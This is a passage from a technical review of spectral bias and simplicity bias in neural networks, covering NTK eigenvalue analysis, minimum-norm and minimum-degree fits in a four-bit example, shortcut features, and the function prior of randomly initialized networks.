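After 30 steps, the network has almost the right average but has learned only a quarter of the difference, because a step that raises the output at u also raises it at v. When the errors at u and v are equal, their corrections reinforce each other, and when the errors are opposite, the corrections mostly cancel. Errors in learning a slowly varying function are similar at nearby inputs, so training corrects them quickly.

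However, the network learns low frequencies first only if the kernel assigns high similarity to nearby inputs, because the equation has no frequency term. If K(u, v) were −0.9, the eigenvalues would swap and the network would learn the difference first.

Learning speeds also cannot explain which feature the network chooses in the four-bit example, because the two features agree on every training input. The choice depends on the kernel between training inputs and conflict inputs.

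### Why eigenvalues fall with frequency

The eigenfunctions are easiest to find when the training inputs cover a circle evenly and the kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs. Multiplying by M then replaces the error at each point with a weighted sum of the errors around it, using the same weights everywhere. Applied to the wave cos kθ, this gives the same wave multiplied by

λ_k = average over all angles φ of K(φ) cos kφ

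The eigenfunctions are therefore waves. The kernel is largest at small angles, where a slow wave hardly changes, so its contributions add up and its eigenvalue is large. A fast wave changes sign many times over the same range, so its contributions mostly cancel and its eigenvalue is small.

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated the eigenvalues for a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer. For even frequencies from 2 upwards, they are proportional to

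(k² + 1)/(k² − 1)²

which falls roughly as 1/k². Going from frequency 10 to 20 divides the eigenvalue by about 4.1, so learning should take about four times as long. The researchers then trained networks on single waves and recorded how long each took to reach an error of 5%. The time grew as k to the power 2.15 in a network of this kind. In two deeper networks, with five and ten hidden layers, the powers were 1.94 and 2.11. This is a close match, considering that the formula assumes an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer.

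Their calculation also includes an exception for networks without bias terms, the adjustable constants usually added to each weighted sum. In these networks, the eigenvalue is zero for every odd frequency from 3 upwards. Training made no significant progress on those frequencies, although the same network could learn higher even ones. Adding bias terms allowed it to learn the odd frequencies too. The eigenvalues correctly predicted these results, but the rule that lower frequencies are learned first would not have.

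Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, extended the theory to high-dimensional spheres. When inputs cover a sphere uniformly, the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, the sphere's version of sine waves, and their degree k takes the place of frequency. For a d-dimensional sphere and even k, Cao and colleagues showed that the eigenvalue is at least of order k^(−d−1) when k is much larger than d, and at least of order d^(−k+1) when d is much larger than k. The second case is more realistic for images. With d near 800, moving from degree 2 to degree 4 divides this bound by about 600,000.

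They also proved that, with enough examples and a wide enough network, the error in the first few eigenfunctions shrinks at least as fast as a rate set by the smallest of their eigenvalues. Lower degrees need fewer examples and narrower networks. A guarantee that slow waves are learned by a certain time does not prove that fast waves are learned later, since fast waves might be learned sooner than their own guarantee requires. *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes* (2026) closes this gap for some models that are linear in their parameters by comparing the latest time the model can learn one wave with the earliest time it can learn another.

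Real data do not cover a sphere evenly, and the eigenfunctions for uneven data are usually impossible to write down. Cao and colleagues tested three uneven distributions, including one that placed three quarters of the inputs in one hemisphere. A network with 4,096 hidden units still learned lower-degree components faster in all three. The exact eigenfunctions depend on uniform data, but the order of learning seems to stay the same when the data are moderately uneven.

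### Networks outside the kernel limit

According to *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025), the kernel result assumes, besides infinite width, special scaling factors, an infinitesimal learning rate, unlimited training time and weights that stay close to their starting values. The last assumption is the most restrictive, because a network whose weights barely move cannot develop new internal features or adapt its kernel to the task.

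Two other arguments for spectral bias do not assume a constant kernel. Rahaman and colleagues showed that the amplitudes in a ReLU network's output fall with frequency, and that an upper limit on them rises with the size of the weights. Training increases the weights only gradually, so the network learns high frequencies later. Xu and colleagues proved that in a tanh network with one hidden layer, the loss from a lower frequency has a larger gradient than the loss from a higher one for nearly all sufficiently small weights. This result applies only to early training from small weights, before they have grown.

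The activation function also affects the strength of the bias. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) shows that for shallow ReLU models, the ratio between the fastest and slowest learning speeds grows as the fourth power of the number of hidden units, and that other activation functions give smaller ratios. Dolean (2026) builds on this result in *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures*.

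Dolean then changed the architecture so that each unit responds only within a small window of the input. In a model that trains only the output weights, this reduced the ratio from 190,000 to 4.5 under squared error. With a loss that compares derivatives, as in some methods for solving differential equations, the same change made the model learn high frequencies before low ones.

Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I Introduction and Applications*, provide a case closer to the choice between two features that both predict the labels perfectly. They tried to recover functions from physics that describe how quantities at different points are correlated. Each function had to satisfy an equation linking its value at z to its value at 1 − z, behave in a known way near zero and match one known value. Infinitely many functions meet these conditions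 exactly, but small networks trained to meet them came within a few percent of the physically correct function in a wide range of theories. Networks with the smooth activation functions tanh or GELU did better than ReLU networks, whose outputs were less smooth.

The researchers attribute this success to spectral bias. The result shows that networks can consistently learn the same function when many fit the data perfectly, but success also requires the correct function to be unusually smooth. The researchers checked this requirement separately and found that the physical functions were among the smoothest candidates.

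### How the data change the frequencies

A function's frequency depends on the coordinates used to describe the inputs. Rahaman and colleagues showed this by training a network to learn waves along a flower-shaped curve in the plane. Adding petals weakened the bias towards slow waves and made the task easier. The plane coordinates of points on the curve oscillate along its length, so a function that varies slowly across the plane can vary quickly along the curve.

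Rescaling an input has a similar effect. The function sin 5x has frequency 5 in x but frequency 1 in u = 5x, so enlarging a feature lowers the frequency of any fixed function of it. This may partly explain why networks in Hermann and colleagues' experiments preferred the linear feature with the larger amplitude. It also means that whether a feature is "low frequency" depends partly on how the data represent it.

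### Exceptions that depend on the measure

Zhai (2025) concludes in *Is the Frequency Principle Always Valid?* that networks tend to learn low frequencies first but don't always do so. In ReLU networks with one hidden layer on an ordinary sphere, a high-frequency component improves faster than a low-frequency one for some starting weights and some distributions of error.

Part of the disagreement may come from the meaning of "faster". Zhai compares absolute rates of change, whereas Rahaman and colleagues tracked the fraction of each wave that the network had learned. In the kernel equation, the absolute rate is ηλ_i c_i, which depends on the size of the error as well as the eigenvalue. With the eigenvalues 1 and 0.1 from the example above, errors of 1 and 20, and a learning rate of 0.1, the first error initially falls by 0.1 per step and the second by 0.2. The second falls faster in absolute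 terms, but only by 1% of its size per step, compared with 10% for the first.

Relative measures can mislead too. Ainslie and Lai (2026), in *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, trained dense networks to solve a simple differential equation and found that the remaining error was equally large at every frequency. The true solution had little amplitude at high frequencies, so the same error was a much larger percentage of it there. This made the networks seem to have a spectral bias, although they had not learned any frequency more slowly than another.

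This could explain some of the evidence from images, because Xu and colleagues measured relative errors and most of the amplitude in their image labels was at low frequencies. It cannot explain Rahaman and colleagues' results with sine waves, where networks learned low frequencies first both when the amplitudes were equal and when they rose with frequency.

### Principal modes of the data

If a network learns the kernel's eigenfunctions in order of eigenvalue, it learns low frequencies first only when they have the largest eigenvalues. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, identify a more general rule for fully connected networks that are extremely wide and deep. They assume that the initial weights have a "critical" size, at which differences between inputs neither vanish nor become chaotic through the layers. The NTK then becomes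 proportional to the correlation between the network's outputs for two inputs. If the inputs are not too large, this output correlation is close to the correlation between the inputs.

The eigenvectors of that correlation table are the dataset's principal modes, the main patterns in which its examples vary together. Such a network first learns the part of the target that aligns with the strongest modes. In many datasets, low frequencies are learned first because they happen to be the strongest modes.

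Combette and colleagues illustrate this by converting a single number into many sine waves and giving those to the network as its inputs. The frequencies of the sine waves come from a bell curve with centre μ and width σ. The eigenvalue for a target of frequency ω is then proportional to

exp(−(ω − μ)²/2σ²) + exp(−(ω + μ)²/2σ²)

With μ = 0, the eigenvalue is largest at ω = 0, which gives the usual spectral bias. With μ = 3 and σ = 1, the eigenvalue at frequency 3 is about 45 times that at frequency 0, so the network would learn a wave of frequency 3 long before a constant.

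This result offers another explanation of why amplitude matters, since making a feature larger increases its share of the variation among the inputs and so strengthens the modes that contain it. Predicting the order of learning would then require the correlations in the training data, which are available before training starts. The derivation covers only networks whose kernel stays constant, so it does not show whether the same rule holds when hidden layers learn new features.

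## What kernel theory predicts where two features disagree

When two features both fit every training label, a very wide network's output on inputs where they disagree depends on how its kernel extends the fit beyond the training set. An exact calculation for the four-bit example shows that the output favours the single bit x₁ over the parity x₂x₃x₄, but a change in the scale of one input reverses this result.

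### Why learning speed cannot decide

On the eight training inputs, x₁ and x₂x₃x₄ are the same list of predictions, so they share one eigenvalue and one learning speed. They differ only on inputs outside the training set. A training step changes the output at such an input x in proportion to the sum of the training errors, each multiplied by the kernel between x and the training input where the error occurs. A simple kernel to try is

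K(x, x′) = exp(x·x′/4)

where x·x′ is the number of bits that agree minus the number that differ. Up to a constant factor, this is the kernel of an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of exponential units. The hidden weights are random, with variance 1/4, and training adjusts only the output weights. Researchers call a network with fixed random hidden weights a random features model.

On the conflict input (+1, −1, +1, +1), x₁ gives +1 and the parity gives −1. Four training inputs differ from it in one bit and have a kernel value of exp(1/2), or 1.65. Three of them have the label +1 and one has the label −1. The other four differ in three bits and have a kernel value of exp(−1/2), or 0.61. One of these has the label +1 and three have the label −1. The labels, weighted by the kernel, add up to

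1.65 × (3 − 1) + 0.61 × (1 − 3) = 2.08

At a training input with the label +1, the same sum is 2.35. If the outputs start at zero, they grow in proportion during training until the training outputs reach ±1, so the output at the conflict input ends at 2.08/2.35 = 0.887. By symmetry, the network follows x₁ on all eight conflict inputs. This happens because three of the four nearest training inputs have the label that x₁ predicts.

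### The minimum-norm fit

Splitting the kernel into features gives the same answer and shows how much each feature contributes. For bits valued ±1,

exp(xᵢxᵢ′/4) = cosh(1/4) + xᵢxᵢ′ sinh(1/4)

Multiplying the four factors gives sixteen terms, one for each product of bits. A product of k bits has the weight

μ_k = cosh(1/4)^(4−k) sinh(1/4)^k

so μ₁ = 0.277 and μ₃ = 0.0166. Each extra bit in the product divides the weight by about four.

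When gradient descent with squared error starts from zero output weights, it reaches the perfect fit with the smallest output weights, the minimum-norm fit. A coefficient c on a product of k bits adds c²/μ_k to the squared norm, so features with little weight in the kernel are expensive. For a blend a x₁ + b x₂x₃x₄ that fits the labels, a + b = 1 and the cost is

a²/μ₁ + b²/μ₃

The cost is lowest when a/μ₁ = b/μ₃, which gives

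a = μ₁/(μ₁ + μ₃) ≈ 0.943 and b ≈ 0.057

Other products would increase the penalty without improving the fit, so their coefficients are zero. On a conflict input, the output is (a − b)x₁ = 0.887x₁, as before.

The parity therefore contributes a little to the output, although a count of signs would suggest complete reliance on x₁. The ratio of a to b stays at about 17 to 1 throughout training, so stopping early would make the outputs smaller but not change the preference.

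### How small the simple feature must be to lose

Now multiply the first input by a constant c, so that the network receives cx₁ instead of x₁. Both features still fit every label, and x₁ still involves fewer bits. In the kernel, however, the weight of x₁ becomes sinh(c²/4) cosh(1/4)³, and that of the parity becomes cosh(c²/4) sinh(1/4)³. The parity has the larger weight when

tanh(c²/4) < tanh(1/4)³ ≈ 0.0147

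which means when c is below about 0.24.

| Scale c of the first input | Coefficient a of x₁ | Output on a conflict input with x₁ = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.943 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.809 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 0.605 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.405 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.145 | −0.71 |

Shrinking x₁ brings each conflict input closer to the training input that differs from it only in x₁. That training input has the label the parity predicts. When c is small enough, that input has enough influence to reverse the sign of the output.

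Amplitude can therefore override simplicity even in this idealized network. The 0.24 threshold is specific to this kernel and would differ with another activation function.

### Amplitude in linear and ReLU networks

Hermann and colleagues used the kernels of wide two-layer networks to derive their result that amplitude hardly matters in linear networks but does matter in nonlinear ones. In their model, feature i has amplitude aᵢ and its average value is +μᵢ in one class and −μᵢ in the other, so a larger μᵢ makes it more predictive. (Here μᵢ is not a kernel weight.) To make the calculation possible, they assumed that inputs vary little within a class and replaced the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation.

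They measured reliance by rescaling one feature and calculating how the learned function's alignment with the original function changed. In a linear network, the two features have equal effects for any amplitudes. In a ReLU network, the first eight derivatives of the alignment are also equal for both features, but the ninth differs. The network is more sensitive to feature 1 when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

When two equally predictive features disagree, the model's prediction follows the one with the larger amplitude. It can also follow a less predictive feature if that feature's amplitude is large enough. For features with predictivities of 90% and 85%, the averages are 1.28 and 1.04, so the less predictive feature needs an amplitude about 1.24 times as large.

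This inequality gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size, because the difference first appears in the ninth derivative. The linear half of the theorem is also weaker than it sounds, because the linear kernel has only one eigenfunction under these assumptions. Rescaling a feature therefore only multiplies the learned function by a constant. This doesn't change the alignment, so the alignment would show no bias however unevenly the network used the two features.

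A linear model can rely more on the larger of two features that each predict the label perfectly. Suppose the two inputs are 2y and y, where y is the label. Many pairs of weights fit, and the smallest are 0.4 and 0.2. On the input (2, −1), where the features disagree, the output is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which matches the sign of the larger feature. In the experiments with linear networks, by contrast, only one linear function fitted the data best.

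Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, trace the difference between linear and nonlinear models to regularization. In their setting, the label depends on a core feature, and a spurious feature is merely correlated with it. In a test similar to scrambling, they replace the core feature with an independent copy and measure how far the output still follows the original label. Ordinary linear regression with more examples than input dimensions does not rely on the spurious feature on average. Adding a penalty on large weights (ridge regression) creates this reliance, because a feature with large variance can contribute a lot to the output through small weights.

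A random features model with far more hidden units than examples provably gives nearly the same outputs as ridge regression, even without an explicit penalty. The implicit penalty gets stronger as the nonlinear part of the activation function grows relative to its linear part. In one experiment with tanh units, the penalty was about 0.05 and the model relied on the spurious feature. With a nearly linear activation function, it was about 0.005 and the reliance almost vanished. This better explains why nonlinearity mattered in the earlier experiments, although it covers only networks with fixed hidden weights.

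Bombari and Mondelli measure a spurious feature's simplicity by the largest eigenvalue of its covariance, which is high when most of the feature's variation lies along a few directions. In tests on photographs of boats and trucks, the more evenly they spread the background's variation over all directions, the less the model relied on the background. With enough data, the penalty that minimizes ordinary test loss lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and increases with the penalty, so choosing the penalty by test loss would not remove this reliance.

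### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

A shortcut is an easy feature that works on most training examples but fails elsewhere, such as a background that usually appears with one kind of bird. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, ask why such features keep their influence after training has ended, when learning speed should no longer matter. They analyse a linear network on clustered data. Cluster k contains a share π_k of the examples, and its centre is m_k from the origin. The average variance within the clusters is s.

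Their first proposition gives the eigenvalues of the kernel. When the centres lie in perpendicular directions, the direction of cluster k has eigenvalue

s + π_k m_k²

so the network learns the directions of large clusters first. Their second proposition gives the size of the weight that the trained network puts on each direction:

w_k = π_k m_k / (s + π_k m_k²)

Suppose 90% of the examples share a shortcut and form one cluster, the other 10% form a second, and both centres are at distance 1. The weights are 0.47 and 0.09 if s = 1, and 0.99 and 0.91 if s = 0.01. When the clusters are tight, the network can fit both, and their sizes mainly affect how fast it learns. When they are spread out, the scatter of the large cluster acts as noise along the direction of the small one, so the network gives that direction less weight. Lim and colleagues therefore consider it risky to assume little variation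 within classes, as Hermann and colleagues' theorem does. They also show that the preference persists under a strong penalty on large outputs, so a bias towards wide margins cannot be its only cause.

For real networks, they measured how closely a set of labels g aligns with the kernel matrix K on 500 training images:

gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

A feature g has high alignment with the kernel when g lies mostly along the kernel's top eigenvectors. In another experiment, a network was trained to classify handwritten digits, and the presence or absence of a small patch in one corner usually matched the label. The patch's alignment with the kernel rose as the patch widened from one pixel to seven.

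On photographs of birds and celebrities, the shortcut labels aligned with the kernel better than the true labels. This is weaker support than it seems, because the researchers chose the shortcut labels from the trained network's predictions on test images. On the bird photographs, for example, the shortcut label is "waterbird" only for waterbirds on water. The network's test predictions matched this label about 83% of the time and the true label about 82%.

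Coloured handwritten digits provide a clearer test because the researchers defined the shortcut by colour alone. Colour agreed with the label on 95% of training images and half of the test images, and it aligned with the kernel much better than the true label did. Early in training, the network's predictions on test images followed colour more closely than the true label. By the end, the network classified about 92% of test images correctly, so it relied mainly on the shape of the digits. Alignment predicted which feature the network learned first here, but not which one dominated after training.

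Alignment was a better predictor in an experiment on dogs and cats in which most cats were dark and most dogs were light. The researchers again chose the shortcut label by looking at predictions. This label is "cat" for dark cats and "dog" for every other animal. In a network trained from scratch, the shortcut label had the higher alignment early and late in training, and the predictions depended on it. In a network pretrained on ImageNet, whose photographs include dogs and cats, the true label had the higher alignment, and the predictions depended more on it. Both networks were trained on the same dog and cat data, so the available features depend on the starting weights as well as on the images.

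The measure failed when Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in the photographs and trained a network from scratch. The background label aligned less well with the kernel than the true label did throughout training, yet the network's test predictions were closer to the background label. Most of the images showed landbirds, and the network first learned to predict "landbird" for every image. The true label is more similar to that constant prediction than the background label is, which raised the true label's alignment.

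### The lowest-degree function that fits

For inputs made of bits, Abbe and colleagues prove a general rule for training that omits part of the input space. The degree of a product is the number of bits in it. Among functions that fit the training data, the minimum-degree interpolator has the smallest total squared coefficient on products of the highest degree. Ties are broken by the total at the next highest degree, and so on. In the four-bit example, this interpolator is x₁.

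Their theorem covers a random features model with d input bits, where the target and the omitted region depend on only a fixed number of those bits. As the number of hidden units and then d go to infinity, the minimum-norm fit approaches the minimum-degree interpolator. Each hidden weight has a typical size of 1/√d, so a hidden unit's response to a product of k bits is about d^(−k/2). The kernel weight of that product is the square of this, d^(−k), so when d is large, using high-degree products adds a great deal to the norm.

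For the exponential kernel exp(x·x′/d) on d input bits, the parity's coefficient b falls from 0.057 at d = 4 to 0.004 at d = 15, even though the eleven extra bits are unrelated to the label.

The bias also depends on the activation function. With ReLU units, products of three bits and of four bits can have weights of the same order, so the bias is weaker. With squared units, single bits have no priority over products of two.

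The rule also predicts a failure on longer problems. Suppose the target is the parity of 15 bits, but no training input has more than r bits equal to −1. Exactly one function of degree r or less fits these data, and when r is below 15, that function is not the parity. When Abbe and colleagues trained a fully connected network on such inputs, lowering r made it learn less of the full parity and more low-degree terms.

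They also tested the rule on three functions of 15 bits with part of the input space missing. A random features model and a Transformer both learned functions very close to the minimum-degree interpolator. A network with four hidden layers, and a two-layer network scaled so that its hidden weights change substantially during training, kept a noticeable share of the higher-degree solution. Larger learning rates could increase that share.

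Transformers were less predictable when the input contained no irrelevant bits. In one test, the target was the parity of four bits, one of which was always +1 in training, so the lower-degree solution ignores that bit. When these four bits were the whole input, the Transformer almost recovered the full parity. When a few irrelevant bits were added, it learned the lower-degree solution instead. The earlier four-bit example also has no irrelevant bits, so a Transformer might not follow x₁ there as closely as the theory suggests.

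The position of a bit can also matter. In a Transformer that reads its input in one direction and receives no other information about position, the rule held for most placements of the relevant bits but failed for two. In one of these, the target was the product of the first two of 16 bits, and the first bit was always +1 in training. The network gave the product a coefficient of 0.55, but the rule predicts one near zero. With explicit position information, the coefficient fell to 0.17.

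Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, show that the rule can also fail when inputs take more than two values. In their example, the label is always 1, the first input is always 1 in training, and every other input takes at least three values. The lowest-degree answer is the constant 1. A random features model with the activation function (1 + z)² instead approaches

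(2/5)x₁ + 3/5

as its width and then the number of inputs grow. Inputs the model should ignore add noise to its output, and avoiding that noise changes which fit is cheapest. The rule holds again for suitable activation functions if the random hidden weights are made extremely small. It also holds if the input values are coded as evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane. Whether a network learns the lowest-degree function can thus depend on how someone has written down the data.

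### Networks that change their kernel

All of these calculations use a fixed kernel or a linear model, but an ordinary network's kernel changes during training. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (Baratin, George and colleagues, 2020) measured this change in VGG19, an image network, on CIFAR-10. By the time the network classified every training image correctly, the kernel's largest and average eigenvalues had both grown more than a hundredfold, with the largest growing fastest. The effective rank, roughly the number of directions that matter in the kernel, fell below 10% of its starting value.

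The kernel also became more similar to the labels. In a toy task where a network had to tell whether a point lay inside a disk, the disk's boundary appeared in the kernel's top eigenfunctions after some training. When Baratin and colleagues mixed ordinary digits with a smaller number of randomly labelled ones, the kernel aligned with the ordinary digits' labels faster and more strongly than with the random ones.

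The initial kernel can still indicate which functions are harder for a network to learn. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, relabelled CIFAR-10 images according to the signs of the initial kernel's eigenfunctions. Real networks took longer to fit the eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues and predicted them less accurately on new images, as the theory implies. But the networks' accuracy often differed greatly from that of models with the kernel frozen at its initial value. The frozen models did better than the networks on these labels but worse on another set of tasks.

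These experiments ranked features that networks learned one at a time, so they do not show that the same ranking decides between two features that fit the same labels. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also found that training mainly strengthens the kernel along the function that the network is learning and barely changes the relative strength of other functions. This speeds up fitting but can hurt accuracy on new images. When two features both fit the training labels perfectly, it is ambiguous which one counts as the function that the network is learning.

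A fixed kernel also predicts that two features with equal weight in the kernel will be used equally by the minimum-norm fit, which seems wrong for some trained networks. When Shah and colleagues trained networks on many equally complex slabs, different runs relied on different slabs. Small random differences in the starting weights may have grown during training, which cannot happen if the kernel stays the same.

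In the four-bit example, the labels' eigenvalue is μ₁ + μ₃. Measurements on the training inputs can show that this sum has grown, but not which part. If μ₁ grew a hundredfold and μ₃ stayed the same, a fit with the new kernel would have a = 0.999. If μ₃ grew a hundredfold instead, a would be 0.14 and the predictions would follow the parity on every conflict input. The first case seems more likely, because training starts with a direct push towards x₁. However, the evidence from networks whose hidden weights change is mixed. In Abbe and colleagues' experiments, the network with four hidden layers and the rescaled two-layer network kept more of the higher-degree solution than the random features model did, but the Transformer did not. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to measure the trained kernel between training inputs and conflict inputs.

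## The bias towards simple functions in randomly drawn networks

Kernel theory explains why a network learns one feature rather than another by how training changes its outputs. Another explanation starts before training, with the functions that a network computes when its weights are random. If most settings of the weights produce simple functions, training could end at a simple function just because there are so many of those settings. This explains trained networks only if gradient descent tends to find functions in proportion to the share of settings that produce them, which is a separate question.

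### From weights to functions

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied this map by drawing the weights at random and recording the resulting function. The function prior P(f) is the probability that a random draw gives the function f. For a classifier, f is the list of labels produced by thresholding the network's outputs, so two networks whose outputs differ in size but never in sign compute the same f.

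A perceptron, a network with no hidden layer, is small enough to work out completely. Suppose it has two input bits, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. On the input 00 it always outputs 0. Its outputs on the other three inputs depend only on the signs of w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂. If the two weights come independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the functions have these probabilities:

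| Weights | Outputs on 01, 10, 11 | Function | P(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| both positive | 1, 1, 1 | x₁ or x₂ | 1/4 |
| both negative | 0, 0, 0 | always 0 | 1/4 |
| only w₁ positive, and larger in size | 0, 1, 1 | x₁ | 1/8 |
| only w₁ positive, and smaller in size | 0, 1, 0 | x₁ and not x₂ | 1/8 |
| only w₂ positive, and larger in size | 1, 0, 1 | x₂ | 1/8 |
| only w₂ positive, and smaller in size | 1, 0, 0 | x₂ and not x₁ | 1/8 |

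Infinitely many pairs of weights give each function the network can compute. Doubling both weights, for example, changes no output. Some functions take up a larger share of the possible weights than others, and no weights give the other ten functions of two bits, including parity. Networks with hidden layers can compute many more functions and have more redundancy, since swapping two hidden units along with their weights also leaves the function unchanged.

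### Kolmogorov and Lempel-Ziv complexity

To test whether P(f) favours simple functions, researchers need a measure of complexity that they can calculate without knowing P(f). They usually start by writing the function as a string. For seven input bits, listing the outputs in numerical order of the inputs gives a string of 128 zeros and ones.

The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has a short program, however long it is. Most strings don't, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself. No algorithm can compute K for every string, since it would have to work out which programs ever stop. K also depends somewhat on the programming language.

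Lempel-Ziv complexity is a computable substitute based on a compression method. The method reads the string from left to right and cuts it into words, each of which is the shortest stretch that has not appeared earlier. A repetitive string needs few words. For a string of n characters, Valle Pérez and colleagues use

K_LZ = log₂(n) × (words reading forwards + words reading backwards)/2

and give the two constant strings a value of log₂(n).

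The features in the four-bit example have strings of 16 characters. Write +1 as 0 and −1 as 1, and let x₁ be the first digit of the input. The method then cuts the two strings as follows:

- x₁: 0 | 00000001 | 1111111
- x₂x₃x₄: 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1011 | 01001

The last word can be a repeat because the string ends there. Reading each string backwards gives the same number of words, so x₁ has a complexity of 4 × 3 = 12 bits and the parity has a complexity of 4 × 6 = 24 bits.

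### The probability bound

The central claim about random networks is an upper bound:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) − b)

The constants a and b depend on the network and on the complexity measure, but not on f. If a = 1, every 10 bits of extra complexity lower the maximum probability by a factor of 1,024.

The bound comes from algorithmic information theory, which defines a string's complexity K as the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. If a universal computer runs a program chosen by coin flips, a particular program of length l comes up with probability 2^(−l), so a string of complexity K appears with probability at least 2^(−K). Levin proved in 1974 that this probability is also at most a constant times 2^(−K), so the string's complexity determines its probability to within a constant factor.

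A neural network is not a universal computer, so only the upper bound on P(f) carries over from this result. Anyone with a description of the network could calculate P(f) for every function and assign short codes to the common ones, as Morse code does for common letters. A function with probability P(f) would get a code about log₂(1/P(f)) bits long. The network's description and this code together make a program that prints f, so K(f) cannot be much larger than the sum of their lengths, and a common function must be simple.

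The argument does not work in reverse. Knowing that f has a short program on an ordinary computer does not let us infer how many settings of a network's weights compute f, so a simple function can be rare among randomly drawn networks.

Valle Pérez and colleagues took the bound from work by Dingle, Camargo and Louis on input-output maps in general, and they list five conditions for it:

- The map has a short description compared with a typical output.
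- There are many more inputs than outputs, which here means many more weight settings than functions.
- The number of possible outputs is large.
- The map is nonlinear.
- Its outputs are mostly not pseudorandom, like the digits of π, which have a short program but look complex to a compression method.

They argue that neural networks meet these conditions, although they consider the last one the least understood. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, point out two limits of the bound. A rigorous proof exists only for true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large enough. The bound also does not show that a network is biased, because it could still hold if all 2^128 functions of seven bits were equally likely.

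A simple function can be rare in random draws. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) looked at a function on five bits whose outputs form the string 1001 repeated eight times. It outputs 1 when the last two input bits are equal, so it is a two-bit parity with its labels reversed. It did not appear in 100 million random draws. The researchers also used the string 0011 repeated eight times, which copies one input bit. The formula above gives both strings a complexity of 20 bits, but networks trained on 16 of the 32 inputs generalized well on the copied bit and less well on the two-bit parity. The networks did worse than guessing on the parity of all five bits.

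The missing function might still be more common than average, because there are 4.3 billion functions of five bits and 100 million draws can reveal only the common ones. The difference in generalization is better evidence that Lempel-Ziv complexity doesn't fully capture how easily networks learn a function. In a larger test with seven bits and 100 training inputs, the networks learned both kinds of parity.

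### Random networks on seven bits

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured P(f) for a network with seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, which can compute almost all of the 2^128 functions. They drew up to 10 billion settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. When they ranked the functions from most to least common, the probability of the function at rank r closely followed

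P = 1/(88.7 r)

where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. They did not fit this number to the data. The formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1%.

If the formula holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. A sample of 10 billion draws covers only about the top eight of these, so the rest is extrapolation. Within the observed range, every common function had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, as the bound predicts. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference. The pattern also held for other measures of complexity, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function and its sensitivity to single-bit flips.

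Functions on photographs are too numerous to list, so the researchers took a network with four convolutional layers, drew its weights 250 times, and recorded how it labelled 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. They estimated the probability of each labelling using the theory of infinitely wide networks. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the share of images with a nearby point that the network labels differently. The more probable labellings had lower ratios. This agrees with the results for seven-bit inputs, but it depends on an approximation and a much cruder measure of complexity.

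### Functions that mostly give one label

For the perceptron, the bias has an exact proof. In their 2019 paper, Mingard and colleagues count the number t of inputs to which a function gives the label 1. They call a function low in entropy if it gives nearly all inputs the same label. For a perceptron with n input bits valued 0 or 1, and weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative, they proved that

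P(t) = 2^(−n) for every t from 0 to 2^n − 1

The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies only their signs. The 2^n choices of signs are equally likely, and each gives a different t. The table for two bits likewise shows that, for each t from 0 to 3, the functions with that t have a total probability of 1/4.

This favours low-entropy functions because there are few of them. With seven bits, only one function has t = 0, and it has probability 1/128. Seven functions with t = 1 share the same total probability, so they average 1/896 each. Far more functions have t near 64, so their average probability is much smaller. Mingard and colleagues also proved that adding ReLU layers strengthens the bias towards low entropy in infinitely wide networks.

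Entropy cannot explain a preference for x₁ over the parity in the four-bit example, since both give each label to half of the inputs. Among the 256 functions that fit, the two with the lowest entropy give the same label to all eight conflict inputs, so they follow x₁ on four of them and the parity on the other four. A bias towards low entropy alone would therefore lead a network to use neither feature consistently.

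However, the perceptron is also biased towards some functions over others with the same entropy. Among functions with t = 64, simple ones such as 0101…, which copies the last input bit, are more common than average. The theorem also depends on how the bits are written. If their values were −1 and +1, reversing every bit would reverse the perceptron's output, so every function would give each label to exactly half of the inputs and the bias towards low entropy would disappear.

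### Ordered and chaotic networks

If random networks are nearly always biased towards simplicity, it is hard to tell whether this bias or something else makes trained networks generalize. In 2025, Mingard and colleagues addressed this by varying the strength of the bias. They used networks with seven input bits, ten hidden layers of 40 tanh units, and random weights whose typical size depends on a scale σ.

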